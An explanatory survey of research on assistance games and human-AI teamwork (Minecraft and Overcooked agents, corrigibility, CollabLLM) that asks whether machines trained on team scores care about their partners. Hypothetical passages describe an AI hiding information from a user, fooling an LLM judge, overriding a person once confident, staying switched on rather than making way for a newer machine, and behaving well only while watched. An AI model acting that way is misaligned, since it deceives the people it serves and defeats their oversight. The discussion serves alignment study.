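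The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two methods modelled on the training of commercial assistants. One assistant learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do. The other received further training to imitate an expert human helper. All three assistants worked with the same simulated partner on unfamiliar houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
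|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues did not run full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method chatbot developers use, because they found it hard to apply to this task. Their results therefore don't show that assistance games work better than that method.

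Sixteen people also took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the expert imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitator 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing the other misplaced blocks after a participant had removed one or two.

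An assistant trained with a simulated partner could therefore still help real people it had never met build houses it had never seen. This is some evidence that the skill carries over to new settings, but weak evidence of concern for those people, because the reward depended only on blocks. A participant's boredom, sore wrist or pleasure in building a roof by hand had no effect on it. The study was formally an assistance game, but its reward left out the person's wellbeing, as the kitchen's team score did, and the study included no situation in which completing the house conflicted with that wellbeing.

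Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. Because the judge would be given the task, fooling the user would not raise the chatbot's return, but asking clarifying questions could. However, the return would be the judge's verdict, so the chatbot could still raise it by fooling the judge.

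### Learning to cooperate at all

Two players can share a payoff and still not know how to coordinate. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study pairs who play many rounds and have to develop a common language as they go. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then learns the reward they both received. Her preference may change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the players do.

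Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs to consider. They give fast algorithms that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall whose average per round approaches zero over time. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

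That limit applies to the worst case, and many real tasks will be easier. The guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm that plans for both players and changes its plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, which no cook does. The result is most useful as a caution against inferring motives from performance, because two players with identical interests can fall well short of their best without either caring less about the outcome.

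### A wrong model of the person

An assistant learns about a person by assuming something about how her preferences lead to her actions. If the assumption is wrong, she may be unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with an example that uses four blocks. A human and a robot have already stacked two, and the human wants either a wide shape or a tall one. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, and then the robot places the last.

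Suppose the robot assumes that she acts as though alone, and starts out 75 per cent sure that she wants the tall shape. In fact she wants the wide one, so she puts a block at the side. Everyone who wants the wide shape would do this, but so would half of those who want the tall one, since they can place their two blocks in either order. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.25 to

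0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability and puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, so it builds the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever the robot initially gives the wrong goal a probability above two-thirds, however rational it assumes she is.

As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects her to choose her move with its reply in mind. Suppose the first robot occasionally makes a random mistake. She then has a slightly better chance of getting the wide shape if she puts a block at the side, and of getting the tall shape if she puts it on top. A robot that follows this reasoning can treat a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, or open to correction, because she can get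 either shape whatever it believed beforehand.

They prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in games where every goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't lower the person's payoff. This result doesn't cover the paperclip game, because the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 of payoff to signal a mixed preference.

The second robot relies on an assumption about people too. If a quarter of users want the wide shape and every user places blocks as though alone, the first robot always builds the tall shape and is right 75 per cent of the time. The second satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape but only half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 62.5 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of worry by arguing that their robot gives people more control even when its model is inaccurate. A user can learn how the second robot interprets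 her and change what she does, whereas no change in her behaviour would help with the first.

A more serious error is to leave the person's actual preferences out of Θ. This gives them a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule they stay at zero whatever the evidence. If every θ the designer included was about food, the machine could watch the cook nurse her burned hand all evening and draw conclusions only about her taste in food, such as that she had stopped liking onions.

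*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that slightly wrong reward functions can lead to catastrophic outcomes. It proposes that the assistant should increase the human's influence over what happens next instead of inferring her reward. It measures this influence as the mutual information between her current action and future states, which is how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about what will follow. If she is equally likely to choose either of two doors and both lead to the same room, the mutual information is zero. If the assistant unlocks a passage so that the doors lead to different rooms, it rises to one bit.

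The paper compares this to a good parent, who gives a child the means to flourish without dictating the outcome. Under certain assumptions, including that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, more influence guarantees a minimum level of average reward. But more influence doesn't always make someone better off. The cook with the burned hand may want someone else to take over for ten minutes, and an assistant that values only her influence has no reason to let her rest.

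### Several people at once

A machine that serves two people can't have both their payoffs as its objective if they want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that maximises some combination of everyone's payoffs, such as their sum, while each person tries to maximise her own. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and people may gain by misleading the robot.

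For example, suppose the office-supply robot now works for two owners, one with θ = 0.6 and the other with θ = 0.1, and maximises the sum of their payoffs. If both are honest, it makes 90 staples, which are worth 36 to the first owner and 81 to the second. If the first owner pretends that her θ is 0.9, the robot makes 50 of each. Each owner then gets 50, so the first owner gains 14 by lying, while the total falls from 117 to 100.

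Fickinger and colleagues show that a classic theorem about voting applies to assistance games with several people when the robot's later actions matter much more to them than what they do while teaching it. In these cases, a deterministic rule must either restrict the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide if everyone is to have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do.

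In another version of the game, people teach the robot by making real choices and living with the results. This gives them less reason to lie, because someone who pretends to like the wrong option gets that option each time. With enough teaching rounds relative to the robot's later actions, she loses more by lying than she could gain from deceiving the robot. Honest choices can still mislead the robot, though, because they show which option each person likes best but not how strongly she prefers it. A robot that follows the majority could give two people something they barely prefer and make a third miserable.

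### Hiding things from someone whose payoff you share

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that an assistant with exactly the human's payoff sometimes has reason to keep information from her. They study games in which neither player sees everything. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given her strictly more information.

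The assistant may interfere because it has information she lacks. Suppose the kitchen machine detects a gas leak and can signal only by covering the clock. The cook can no longer see the time, but if she knows the code, she learns about the leak, which is far more important. Emmons and colleagues show that this can be the best policy even when both players act optimally. They also prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference if we judge the assistant's policy as a whole rather than action by action. The cook learns more overall from a machine that covers the clock only when there is a leak than from one that never covers it.

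A machine can also interfere with what a human sees in order to learn her preferences. For example, a cook who considers only the immediate result of each choice might always buy the cheapest oil, whichever flavour she likes. If the machine hides the prices once, her choice reveals her taste, and the machine can use that knowledge for months. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive to interfere disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the machine what she prefers.

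If someone makes more mistakes when she has all the information, the assistant may have a further incentive to withhold some of it to make her decision easier. Parents do this with small children, but many adults would resent being treated this way.

Emmons and colleagues don't call any of this deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Someone new to the assistant may not know its policy and could then easily be misled. The paper's results also make secrecy harder to interpret. An assistant that hides something might be serving its own goals, or it might have fully adopted the person's payoff and judged that she would be better off not knowing.

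### Deference and service

A machine in an assistance game will often watch, ask and accept correction. In the basic game, it defers to the person because it can learn about θ from her behaviour, not because it respects her decisions. As it becomes more certain of θ, it has less to gain by deferring.

Suppose the machine is considering whether to send the cook home. Going home is either worth 10 to her or costs her 10, and the machine gives the good outcome a probability p. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. It can also ask her for free and do as she says, but she misjudges what is good for her 5 per cent of the time. The expected value of asking is then

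10p × 0.95 − 10(1 − p) × 0.05 = 10p − 0.5

Asking her is better than sending her home unasked only while p is below 0.95. A machine that is 97 per cent sure sends her home without asking, even if she would have said no. Its objective hasn't changed, and by its own estimate this serves her better than asking would. If that estimate is wrong, she is the person best placed to correct it, but the machine no longer asks her.

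Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot has a similar limit. Once the human's move has identified her goal, the robot follows the policy it would have followed if it had known the goal from the start. This is what she wants if the goal is right, but θ is fixed in their game, so she can't change her mind. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game, her preference can change every round, so the assistant always has a reason to observe what she does next.

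Caring about someone, in the sense of giving weight to her welfare, is closer to serving her than to deferring to her, since a parent who loves a child may still overrule her. A designer who wants the machine to keep deferring after it has become confident could make θ include how much the person values deciding for herself. If being overruled lowers the cook's payoff by 15 and going home is otherwise worth 10 to her, sending her home against her will lowers her payoff by 5. The machine then has a reason to accept her answer even when it is certain about everything else, provided it has learned how much she values deciding for herself.

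## Training with human partners for a team score

Research on cooperation between people and machines often uses a team score like the one in the kitchen example. Much of it uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped restaurant kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

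In the simplified game, two cooks move around a small grid, carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Each delivery gives both players the same reward, whoever did the work, so this is a common-payoff game in which the human helps produce the reward. Like the earlier team score, the reward does not measure whether the person is bored, hurried or hurt.

### Practice with copies

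The simplest way to train a machine for such a game is self-play, in which it practises with a copy of itself. Self-play has worked very well in competitive games such as Go, but in cooperative games it tends to produce machines that can play only with copies of themselves.

In one Overcooked kitchen, for example, the cooks walk in a ring around a central counter, and they can go clockwise or anticlockwise as long as they both go the same way. An agent trained by self-play has a copy of itself as its partner, and the two always choose the same direction, so the agent never has to learn what to do when a partner comes the other way. When Zhang and colleagues trained several agents separately by self-play, some went clockwise from a particular corner and others anticlockwise.

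Most tasks involve several arbitrary choices like this. If two machines each settle four two-way choices at random, they have a (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen, chance of agreeing on all of them.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents do with unfamiliar partners, using a version of the game where two cooks must agree, without talking, on one of three salads. Each cook has to supply one of the ingredients. Agents that had trained together succeeded in every game with their own partners, but in only 18.75 per cent of games with partners from other training runs. Even agents from different runs that had settled on the same salad often failed together, apparently because each pair had also developed its own habits for making it.

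Sharing a payoff with their new partners didn't prevent this. Researchers treat working with someone unfamiliar as a separate skill, called zero-shot coordination.

### More varied partners

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, describe two early remedies. Carroll and others (2019) recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, trained a program to imitate them, and then trained a machine with that program, rather than a person, as its partner. Strouse and others (2021) used no human data. They saved copies of self-play agents at several stages of training, so that the machine practised with beginners as well as experts, and it cooperated well with real people afterwards.

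Many later methods follow the second approach and train the machine to increase its average return over a population of simulated partners. Suppose half the partners go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, and a pair serves ten soups if both go the same way and none otherwise. A machine that always goes clockwise averages five soups, while one that waits to see which way its partner turns might serve nine with everyone. Training therefore favours waiting, which a person playing with the machine would probably find polite.

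In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) added a way to recognise a partner's style. They recorded games between programs and trained a neural network to compress a stretch of play into eight numbers and predict the player's next moves from them. They grouped these summaries into styles, used the network to generate practice partners of each style, and trained the machine to cooperate with all of them.

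During a game, the machine keeps a weight for each style and lowers the weights of styles that predict its partner's moves badly. It then shares part of the total weight equally among all the styles. This keeps every style under consideration, so the machine can respond when a partner changes her approach halfway through. In tests where the researchers swapped one simulated partner for another mid-game, a version without the sharing step failed to adjust and scored worse.

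The study used human players only for testing. Each of the 119 participants played one four-minute game with each of three agents. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. Participants also trusted the new agent more than the simplest agent and rated its teamwork as more fluent. The simplest agent had trained with a population of partners but could not recognise styles. In preliminary tests with programs, the new agent averaged about 606 points, and the next best method averaged 549.

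Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, changed the reward as well as the partners. They first trained a pool of simulated teams and gave each team m a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1. A second network watches the current game and estimates p(m), the probability that the play came from team m. The estimated quality of the current play is then

Q = Σ p(m)S(m)

The machine's reward is the task score plus a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps, with no penalty if Q falls. Suppose there are two reference teams, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.3. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the current play is the strong team's, Q is 0.42. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, Q becomes 0.66, and the bonus is proportional to the increase of 0.24.

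Thirty people tested this agent after training. Ten played alone with a machine, and the other twenty formed ten teams of two people and a machine. Sheng and Paleja compared the agent with two others trained on varied partners, and reported significant gains over both in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In one two-player kitchen, their agent scored 251.4 on average, and the others scored 217.0 and 173.7. In one three-player kitchen, their agent averaged 479.1, and the others averaged 435.1 and 423.0. Participants still trusted machine teammates less than human ones.

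The steering bonus rewards a machine for drawing its team towards patterns of play that scored well in teams of programs. If a person likes to work at her own end of the kitchen but the strong teams kept swapping places, the machine earns the bonus by getting her to swap. Her preference affects Q only if it changes how closely the team's play resembles a strong team's.

### Partners that adapt and partners with slow hands

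People adjust to a machine while it adjusts to them. To prepare a machine for this, Biswas and colleagues trained in stages. They began with simple partners that each followed a fixed plan, then trained a second set of partners to adapt to those, and finally trained the machine with the adaptive partners. They kept the partners frozen at each stage so that the machine and its partners could not develop habits that only they shared.

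The adaptive partners had learned to wait and see which salad the other player was making. The final machine learned to go first, committing to a salad before its partner did in about four games out of five. When it went first, the partner chose the same salad 84 per cent of the time. In another version of the game, where each partner could make only some of the salads, the machine learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to see how its partner responded. If the response showed that the partner couldn't make that salad, in 61 per cent of cases the machine switched to one the partner could make.

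Again, people took part only in testing. Twenty-five participants each played two rounds of five games with the new agent and two with its strongest competitor. Teams delivered the salad in 79.6 per cent of games with the new agent and 52.0 per cent with the competitor, and they improved during a round only with the new agent. Participants also felt less hurried with the new agent and rated it as more adaptive, at 4.42 against 2.56.

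This is useful teamwork, but the machine was learning what its partner could do rather than what she would like. Any of the three salads the team can make counts as a success, so the score is just as good if a person who hates tomatoes ends up making the tomato salad because the machine reached for a tomato first.

Simmons and colleagues made simulated partners more like people in another way, by slowing them down. In their game, two players land a spacecraft, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners take between 140 and 190 milliseconds on average to respond to what they see, need a further pause before the next action, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. They learned to play under these limits and developed habits suited to them.

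Twenty people played the game alone for comparison. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the slowed partners and 6.12 for ordinary agents. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the slowed partners differed from the people by 4.12 and the ordinary agents by 7.41, while two random halves of the human group differed by 1.19. The slowed partners played more like people than the ordinary agents did, but were still easy to tell from people.

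Machines trained with the slowed partners did about as well as the best alternatives when tested with the same unfamiliar programs. A planned study will have 100 people play alongside the machines, but until then nobody knows whether the added realism helps teams that include people. There is some reason to expect that it will, since among Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistants, those trained with near-perfect builders did worst.

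### More varied kitchens

According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and others (2025) got around the problem with self-play by training a single agent with copies of itself in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. Because the pots kept moving, habits that depended on their location were of little use. The agent learned to cooperate with people without ever practising with a different partner.

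Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained six agents by self-play across random kitchens and saved a frozen copy of each early, midway and late in training. A new agent then trained with these copies as partners, also in random kitchens. In a simpler game where two players must reach the same goal, an agent trained by Jha's method scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar.

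During training, the machine also had to predict the next state of the game. That state depends partly on the partner's move, so predicting it accurately requires some model of the partner. When trained without this task, the machine cooperated less well with unfamiliar agents.

Seventy-three people took part in a study to test the result. Each was assigned to one of two kitchens and played one short game with each of six agents. The new agent scored significantly higher with them than any of the other five, even though four of those had trained in the test kitchens and it had not. Participants rated it the best at adapting to them, less frustrating, and less often in the way.

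The machine trained for three billion steps with programs. In the whole human test, this type of machine took only 14,600 steps with people, and it did not learn from those steps because its training was over. Any consideration it showed those 73 people therefore came from practising with programs.

### Sharing coins with people

In all these games the machine and the person earn the same reward, so the machine never has to choose between its own points and the person's. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied a game where it does. In Coins, two players are each assigned a colour and collect coins of both colours. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

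Taking the other player's coin therefore changes the total by 1 − 2 = −1, while taking one's own changes it by +1. If two selfish players grab everything, about half the coins will be the wrong colour and the total will stay around zero. A player who puts a weight of w on the other player's payoff values taking her coin at 1 − 2w, and so should leave it for her if w is above one half.

McKee and colleagues used the target angles from the earlier apple-picking experiments instead of a weight. Selfish agents had an angle of 0° and prosocial agents 45°, an equal split. Through self-play, the selfish agents learned to take every coin, and the prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers made a clumsy version of each type by replacing half of its actions.

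They then ran three studies with 501 people in total, none of whom took part in training.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Played 12 one-minute games with all four agents and compared them | $2.50 plus a bonus of $7.43 |
| 2 | 99 | Did the same under rules with no negative payoffs | $2.50 plus a bonus of $6.77 |
| 3 | 301 | Played one game with one agent, then chose to play again with it or alone | $1.25 plus a bonus of $1.25 |

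In the first study each point was worth 10 cents, so the average bonus corresponds to about six points per game. In the second, every payoff was 2 points higher and each point was worth 2 cents.

In all three studies, people rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. In the first two, they preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one, probably because the clumsy one was worse at taking their coins. Overall, the more competent an agent seemed compared with another, the less people tended to prefer it.

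People liked agents they scored well with, but their impressions of the agents' warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than their scores did. In the third study, they were more likely to play again with an agent that had seemed warm, while perceived competence made no significant difference. Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents. One got so angry with a selfish agent that they felt like erasing it from the game.

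The prosocial agents come closer to concern than anything in the Overcooked experiments. They gave up points they could have taken, which spared a human stranger a larger loss. They did this after training had ended, when nobody was computing the reward for a fair split. But an agent that had learned only to avoid coins of the wrong colour would behave the same way. We can't tell from the ratings whether the agents were concerned for their partners or had learned only to avoid those coins, because people rated how warm an agent seemed and could see only its moves.

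### Conversations as a team task

Chatbots can also train for the result of joint work with users. A chatbot rewarded for each reply separately gets little reward for asking what the user wants, since a question doesn't finish the task. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation.

A second language model plays the user. It has a goal, such as a document it wants written, and reveals what it wants as the conversation goes on. To evaluate a possible reply, the system simulates several ways the conversation could continue, scores each complete conversation, and takes the average. The score has three parts:

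score = task result − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's mark

The task result measures how good the final document, program or answer is. Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and it is weighted by λ as a penalty for taking up her time and effort. The judge is another language model, which scores how engaging and interactive the conversation was. Its score is the closest the formula comes to measuring the user's satisfaction.

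Suppose λ is 0.0002 per token, a token being a word or part of one. If the chatbot asks a question first, the conversation might take 1,000 tokens and end with a task result of 0.9 and a judge's mark of 0.7, for a score of 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.4. If it starts writing immediately, the conversation might take only 600 tokens but end with a result of 0.5 and a mark of 0.5, for a score of 0.5 − 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.88. Asking first scores higher, even though it takes more of the user's time.

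The length penalty can't exceed 1. At this rate it reaches that limit at 5,000 tokens, after which the chatbot can take up any amount of the user's time without lowering its score further.

Real people took part only at the end, when 201 of them tested the trained model. They were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with it than with the comparison models and spent 10.4 per cent less time on the task. *SpeakRL* (2025) has a similar aim, and rewards a model for asking clarifying questions when a request leaves something out. In both cases, the user's wishes matter much more than they do in Overcooked, because they define the task. But the reward covers only what the user wants from this piece of work, so a finished document still gets a higher reward than an unfinished one even if the user ought to stop writing and go to bed.

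### Whose payoff is in the return

The systems differ greatly in how they train, but much less in what they reward.

| System | What the machine's return counts | Partner in training | People in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Team's dishes, with a bonus for speed | Generated programs | 119 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Team's dishes | Frozen self-play agents | 73 |
| Sheng and Paleja | Team's dishes and a steering bonus | Frozen simulated teams | 30 |
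| Biswas and colleagues | Team's salads | Frozen adaptive agents | 25 |
| Simmons and colleagues | A safe landing, minus fuel | Slowed programs | 20, playing alone |
| McKee and colleagues | Own points, minus a penalty for missing the target split | A copy of itself | 501 |
| *CollabLLM* | Task result, minus length, plus a judge's mark | A language model playing a user | 201 |

Only McKee and colleagues' return includes the other player's own points. The others contain a joint result and sometimes a penalty that incidentally applies to something the partner does. In the landing game, for example, each second of side thrust deducts about 1 point and each second of main-engine thrust deducts 15. If a person controls the side thrusters, the score falls slightly whenever she presses the button. But the penalty is for fuel, and it would be the same if pressing the button were painful or fun.

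During training, the partner is usually a program with no interests that the machine could neglect. A simulated cook controlled by a frozen model doesn't get tired, and a program that plays a chatbot's user doesn't need sleep. The experiments with people also leave out most of their interests. Li and colleagues paid participants up to $3 extra for good performance, which gave them a reason to pursue the same score as the machine for half an hour. This is a sensible way to study teamwork, but people at work have many interests that no bonus aligns with the score.

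### Prediction as a first step towards concern

Supporters of the kinship argument could reply that one must be able to tell that a partner is struggling before one can care that she is. A machine that models its partner has at least the beginnings of this ability, which Rosseau and colleagues' simple learners lacked.

There is good evidence that Zhang and colleagues' machine does this. The researchers could tell a simulated partner's stage of training from the machine's internal activity better than chance, and more accurately as the game went on. The same method worked roughly with people, since the participants it classed as most skilled reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The machine also predicted people's movements better than chance.

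The machine also acts on this information. In one situation, it is holding an onion between two pots, the nearer of which needs two more onions and the farther one. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, because the partner will probably bring the second onion. With a weak partner, it tends to use the farther pot, so that at least one soup gets cooked. In another kitchen, it tends to keep out of a weak partner's way. An observer could easily describe this behavior as patience with a beginner.

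However, all of this information is useful for making soup, which is enough to explain why the machine acquired it. Predicting people well doesn't require caring about them. Zhang and colleagues found that the machine tracks a partner's broad skill, not their detailed intentions. Skill is also different from welfare. An expert cook may be miserable and an unskilled one happy, so a machine that adapts to skill would treat them wrongly if the aim were to help whoever needed it.

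The practice partners that Li and colleagues used would allow a direct test. The researchers had given the original programs likes and dislikes, so that one might earn 20 points for washing a plate and another might lose 30. These points counted toward the partners' own training rewards, while the machine trained on the team's. The machine could therefore learn that a certain kind of partner leaves the plates dirty, and wash them itself to keep the dishes coming. The test would be to pair the machine with a partner that washes plates and loses 30 points each time, and see what the machine does.

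Suppose the machine could wash the plate instead, but the team would lose 5 points. If only the team's reward counted, the machine should let the partner wash. If the partner's loss of 30 counted equally, taking over would be worth −5 + 30 = 25. A machine that was trained only on the team's reward and took over anyway would be giving up points to spare its partner, and the usefulness of prediction would not easily explain that. None of these studies made this comparison.

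A machine might conceivably pass this test by accident. After adapting to thousands of partners, it could have a general habit of doing whatever its partner seems slow to do, even when this lowers the score. Training on the team's reward would tend to gradually remove the habit where it often lowered the score, but the habit could survive in situations that rarely occurred.

The reply is right that a machine would need to understand people to care about them, and these methods are a practical way to build some of that understanding. A designer who wanted to add the partner's own payoff to the return could use the same networks to estimate it. But learning to understand a partner doesn't make a machine any more likely to start caring about her. If the machine is trained on a team score, a better model of the cook helps it predict when she will drop the pan, and its reason to catch the pan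 is that losing the soup would lower the score.

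## Caring about a partner, caring about the score, and using the partner

One machine catches a falling pan to save the soup, and another catches it to keep the cook from getting burned, but an observer would see the same movement. In a common-payoff game, different motives normally lead to the same behavior, and at least four could make a machine a good teammate. It could care about the cook, value only the score, follow habits it learned in this kitchen, or use the cook for an end of its own, such as staying switched on, if good scores serve that end.

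A machine that values only meals also treats the cook as a means, but it treats itself the same way and would let a better machine replace it.

If machines with these four motives take the same actions in every training situation, the return can't determine which motive a machine acquires. That depends on other things, such as what the network learned earlier, which motive is easiest for it to represent, or chance differences in its starting values. The machine may also acquire a mixture of motives, as people do.

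### Four changes to the kitchen

The motives lead to different actions in situations that never arose in training. Here are four examples, which assume the cook and the machine serve 100 meals a shift.

In one case, the owner lets the machine choose its partner. Replacing the cook with a second machine would raise output to 120 meals, but the cook needs the job. In another, on the cook's last evening before she moves away, the fryer is spitting oil. The machine can run the fryer slowly and serve 10 fewer meals, or let her get burned at closing time, when the injury no longer affects the count. In a third, after she has left the kitchen for good, the machine is putting out the bins and finds that she has slipped on the ice. In the last, set while she still works there, the kitchen would serve 110 meals if a newer machine replaced this one.

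| Motive | Replacing the cook | Sparing her the burn | Helping her on the ice | Making way for a newer machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for her | Keeps her if the job matters enough to her | Spares her if the burn is bad enough | Helps | Makes way if she would be better off |
| Interest in the score | Replaces her | Lets her get burned | Leaves her there | Makes way |
| Use of her for its own end | Replaces her if that serves its end | Lets her get burned | Leaves her there | Stays if it can |
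| Habit | Treats any partner as it treated her | Does what it did in the most similar scene | Helps only if something looks familiar | Carries on |

The row for concern contains so many conditions because concern comes in degrees. Suppose the machine counts each meal as 1 and gives her welfare a weight of w, and that losing the job would be as bad for her as losing 50 meals is for the kitchen. The machine keeps her if 50w is greater than the 20 extra meals, so w must be above 0.4. If the burn is as bad as losing 40 meals, the machine spares her when 40w is greater than 10, so w must be above 0.25. A machine with w = 0.3 would therefore protect her from the oil but give her job away. The ice is the most sensitive test because no meals are at stake, so any weight above zero is enough.

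If the cook were coming back the following week, even a machine that values only meals could have a reason to prevent the burn. But it would take good care of her only while she was hard to replace. If an available replacement would raise output by 20 meals a shift, to 120, the machine would have a reason to let the accident happen and send her home.

A designer might add such accidents to training and deduct 40 points for an injury, so that sparing the cook earns 90 points and letting her get burned earns 60. The machine will probably learn to spare her, which is an improvement. But a machine that cares only about the new score will also spare her, so that accident can no longer be used to test its motive. The test has to use situations that training didn't reward.

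Passing several varied tests can be good evidence of concern. Suppose we give each of the four motives a 25 per cent probability at the start, and expect a machine with concern to help on the ice 95 per cent of the time, a machine run by habit 40 per cent of the time, and the other two 5 per cent of the time. If the machine helps, the probability of concern rises to about 66 per cent. If it helps again in a scene quite unlike a kitchen, where habit would also produce help only 5 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 97 per cent.

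These figures assume that the machine doesn't realise it is being tested. A machine that uses people for its own ends has good reason to help while its owner is watching. If such a machine would recognise both tests and help 95 per cent of the time, then after two successes, a machine is as likely to be using people as to care about them, at about 49 per cent each.

### Cooperation without altruism

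Psychologists and philosophers face a similar problem with people. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) reviews theories of how people coordinate and gives the example of two neighbours who enter a burning building from different sides and can't talk to each other. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. The neighbours save two children if both go to the first room, one if both go to the second, and none if they split up.

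Both should obviously go to the first room. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why, because it assumes that each player chooses based on what she expects the other to do. Going to the first room is best only if the other neighbour goes there too, and he faces the same question. Yet in experiments with such games, called Hi-Lo games, almost everyone chooses the better option.

According to theories of team reasoning, people solve the problem by each asking "What do we want?", finding the best plan for the group, and doing their part in it. The neighbours can do this without caring about each other, since both may care only about the children. Colman and Gold accordingly distinguish cooperation, which benefits two or more people including oneself, from altruism, which aims only to benefit others or involves giving something up to benefit them. A machine could reason well in this way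 about meals without any altruism towards the cook.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory differently, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. Bacharach's team reasoner maximises a payoff for the group. If that payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs, she cooperates even when she is certain that her partner won't, because 0 + 5 is more than 1 + 1. Sugden's team reasoner cooperates only if she has good reason to expect the same from her partner, and never knowingly accepts less than the 1 she could secure alone.

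Bacharach's player acts for the team's total, so she gives up a point to let her partner gain 4, but she would also take 4 points from her partner to gain 5 herself. Bacharach accepted that maximising a group's payoff could even mean sacrificing one member for the rest, and suggested that identifying with a group might explain suicide bombers. Self-sacrifice for a team is therefore poor evidence of concern for the individual teammate.

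How such a reasoner would treat the cook depends on what it counts as the team. If the team is whoever works in the kitchen, the best plan is to replace her and serve 120 meals. If the team is this machine and this cook, replacing her would end the team, so the team couldn't carry out that plan. Sugden's version protects her more, because a plan that leaves her worse off than she would be on her own is not in the players' common interest. But this protection lasts only as long as the partnership, so it doesn't cover the woman on the ice, who is no longer a partner.

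Many economists would say that people may reason in the ordinary way but have social preferences, meaning that they care about other people's payoffs as well as their own. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives her partner's payoff the same weight as her own always cooperates, as Bacharach's team reasoner does. On this view, a good teammate's conduct could easily come from altruism.

Defenders of team reasoning reply that social preferences can't explain Hi-Lo games. If each neighbour adds w times the other's payoff to his own, payoffs of 2 and 1 become 2(1 + w) and 1 + w. As Colman and Gold point out, this is still a Hi-Lo game, with larger payoffs. A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain these games either, because the two players always get the same payoff.

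Preferences can still produce the right choice if they cover more than payoffs. Suppose each neighbour values doing his part in the best joint plan at 2 points. Going to the first room is then worth at least 2 points, whatever the other neighbour does, and going to the second is worth at most 1. So the opposing view can work, but only if it includes a preference for doing one's part, which is not the same as concern for a partner's welfare.

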